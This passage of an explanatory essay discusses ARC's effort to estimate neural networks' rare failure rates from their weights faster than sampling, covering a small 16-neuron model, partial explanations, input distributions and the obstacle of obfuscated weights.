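The next model that ARC studied closely reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. It is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for neurons whose function it could recognise. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one. Several others compute the largest number with one position left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But ARC understood only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the rest have dense connections. ARC also had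 no way to handle the errors in its approximations, so it could not turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues had similar trouble with the unexplained remainder in their compact proofs.

ARC says it would count matching sampling on this model as "a major research breakthrough". Sampling is hard to match here because the network is so small. One run takes about 5,800 FLOPs, so a processor that does a trillion operations per second can do 10,000 runs in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, enough runs to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A lack of computing power can't explain why such a small model is hard to analyse. Researchers can read every weight and test any theory immediately, but they still can't efficiently derive the failure rate from the weights.

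### Reasons to expect progress, and reasons not to

The best reason for optimism is that some algorithms can beat sampling. Wu and colleagues show this for wide random networks with both a theorem and measurements, and the advantage grows as events become rarer, which is where sampling is weakest. ARC also reports algorithms that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating what share of assignments satisfies a random logical formula. Counting those assignments exactly is still hard, but the algorithms only need to be approximately right on typical formulas.

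ARC argues more broadly that surprising behaviour needs a cause. If a network's average output is far from a good estimate for random weights, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Something in the weights must produce it, and an explanation could in principle identify what. That seems plausible to me, but the explanation might be too long to use, or nobody might be able to find it.

*A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure, and that on simple test cases "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC also has no complete account of what kinds of structure exist or how to write them down. Without a definition of "mechanistic", the matching sampling principle would be hard to disprove, because its defenders could always reply that a better explanation exists.

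Another gap is that nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would allow sampling here, on the grounds that the world's data has not been shaped to look good in tests, as a trained model may have been. A program could learn the distribution of inputs from examples and then calculate the model's behaviour on it. In the simplest case, where only the mean of a normal distribution is unknown, this takes fewer examples than estimating the behaviour by running examples through the model. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases, and applying the method to a language model would require a description of ordinary text good enough to include rare and dangerous prompts.

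Even if all of this worked, the estimator might need information from the training run. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, no practical analysis of the finished network could recover its structure. ARC proposes recording the structure while training creates it, which a company can do for its own models but a researcher who downloads the finished weights can't.
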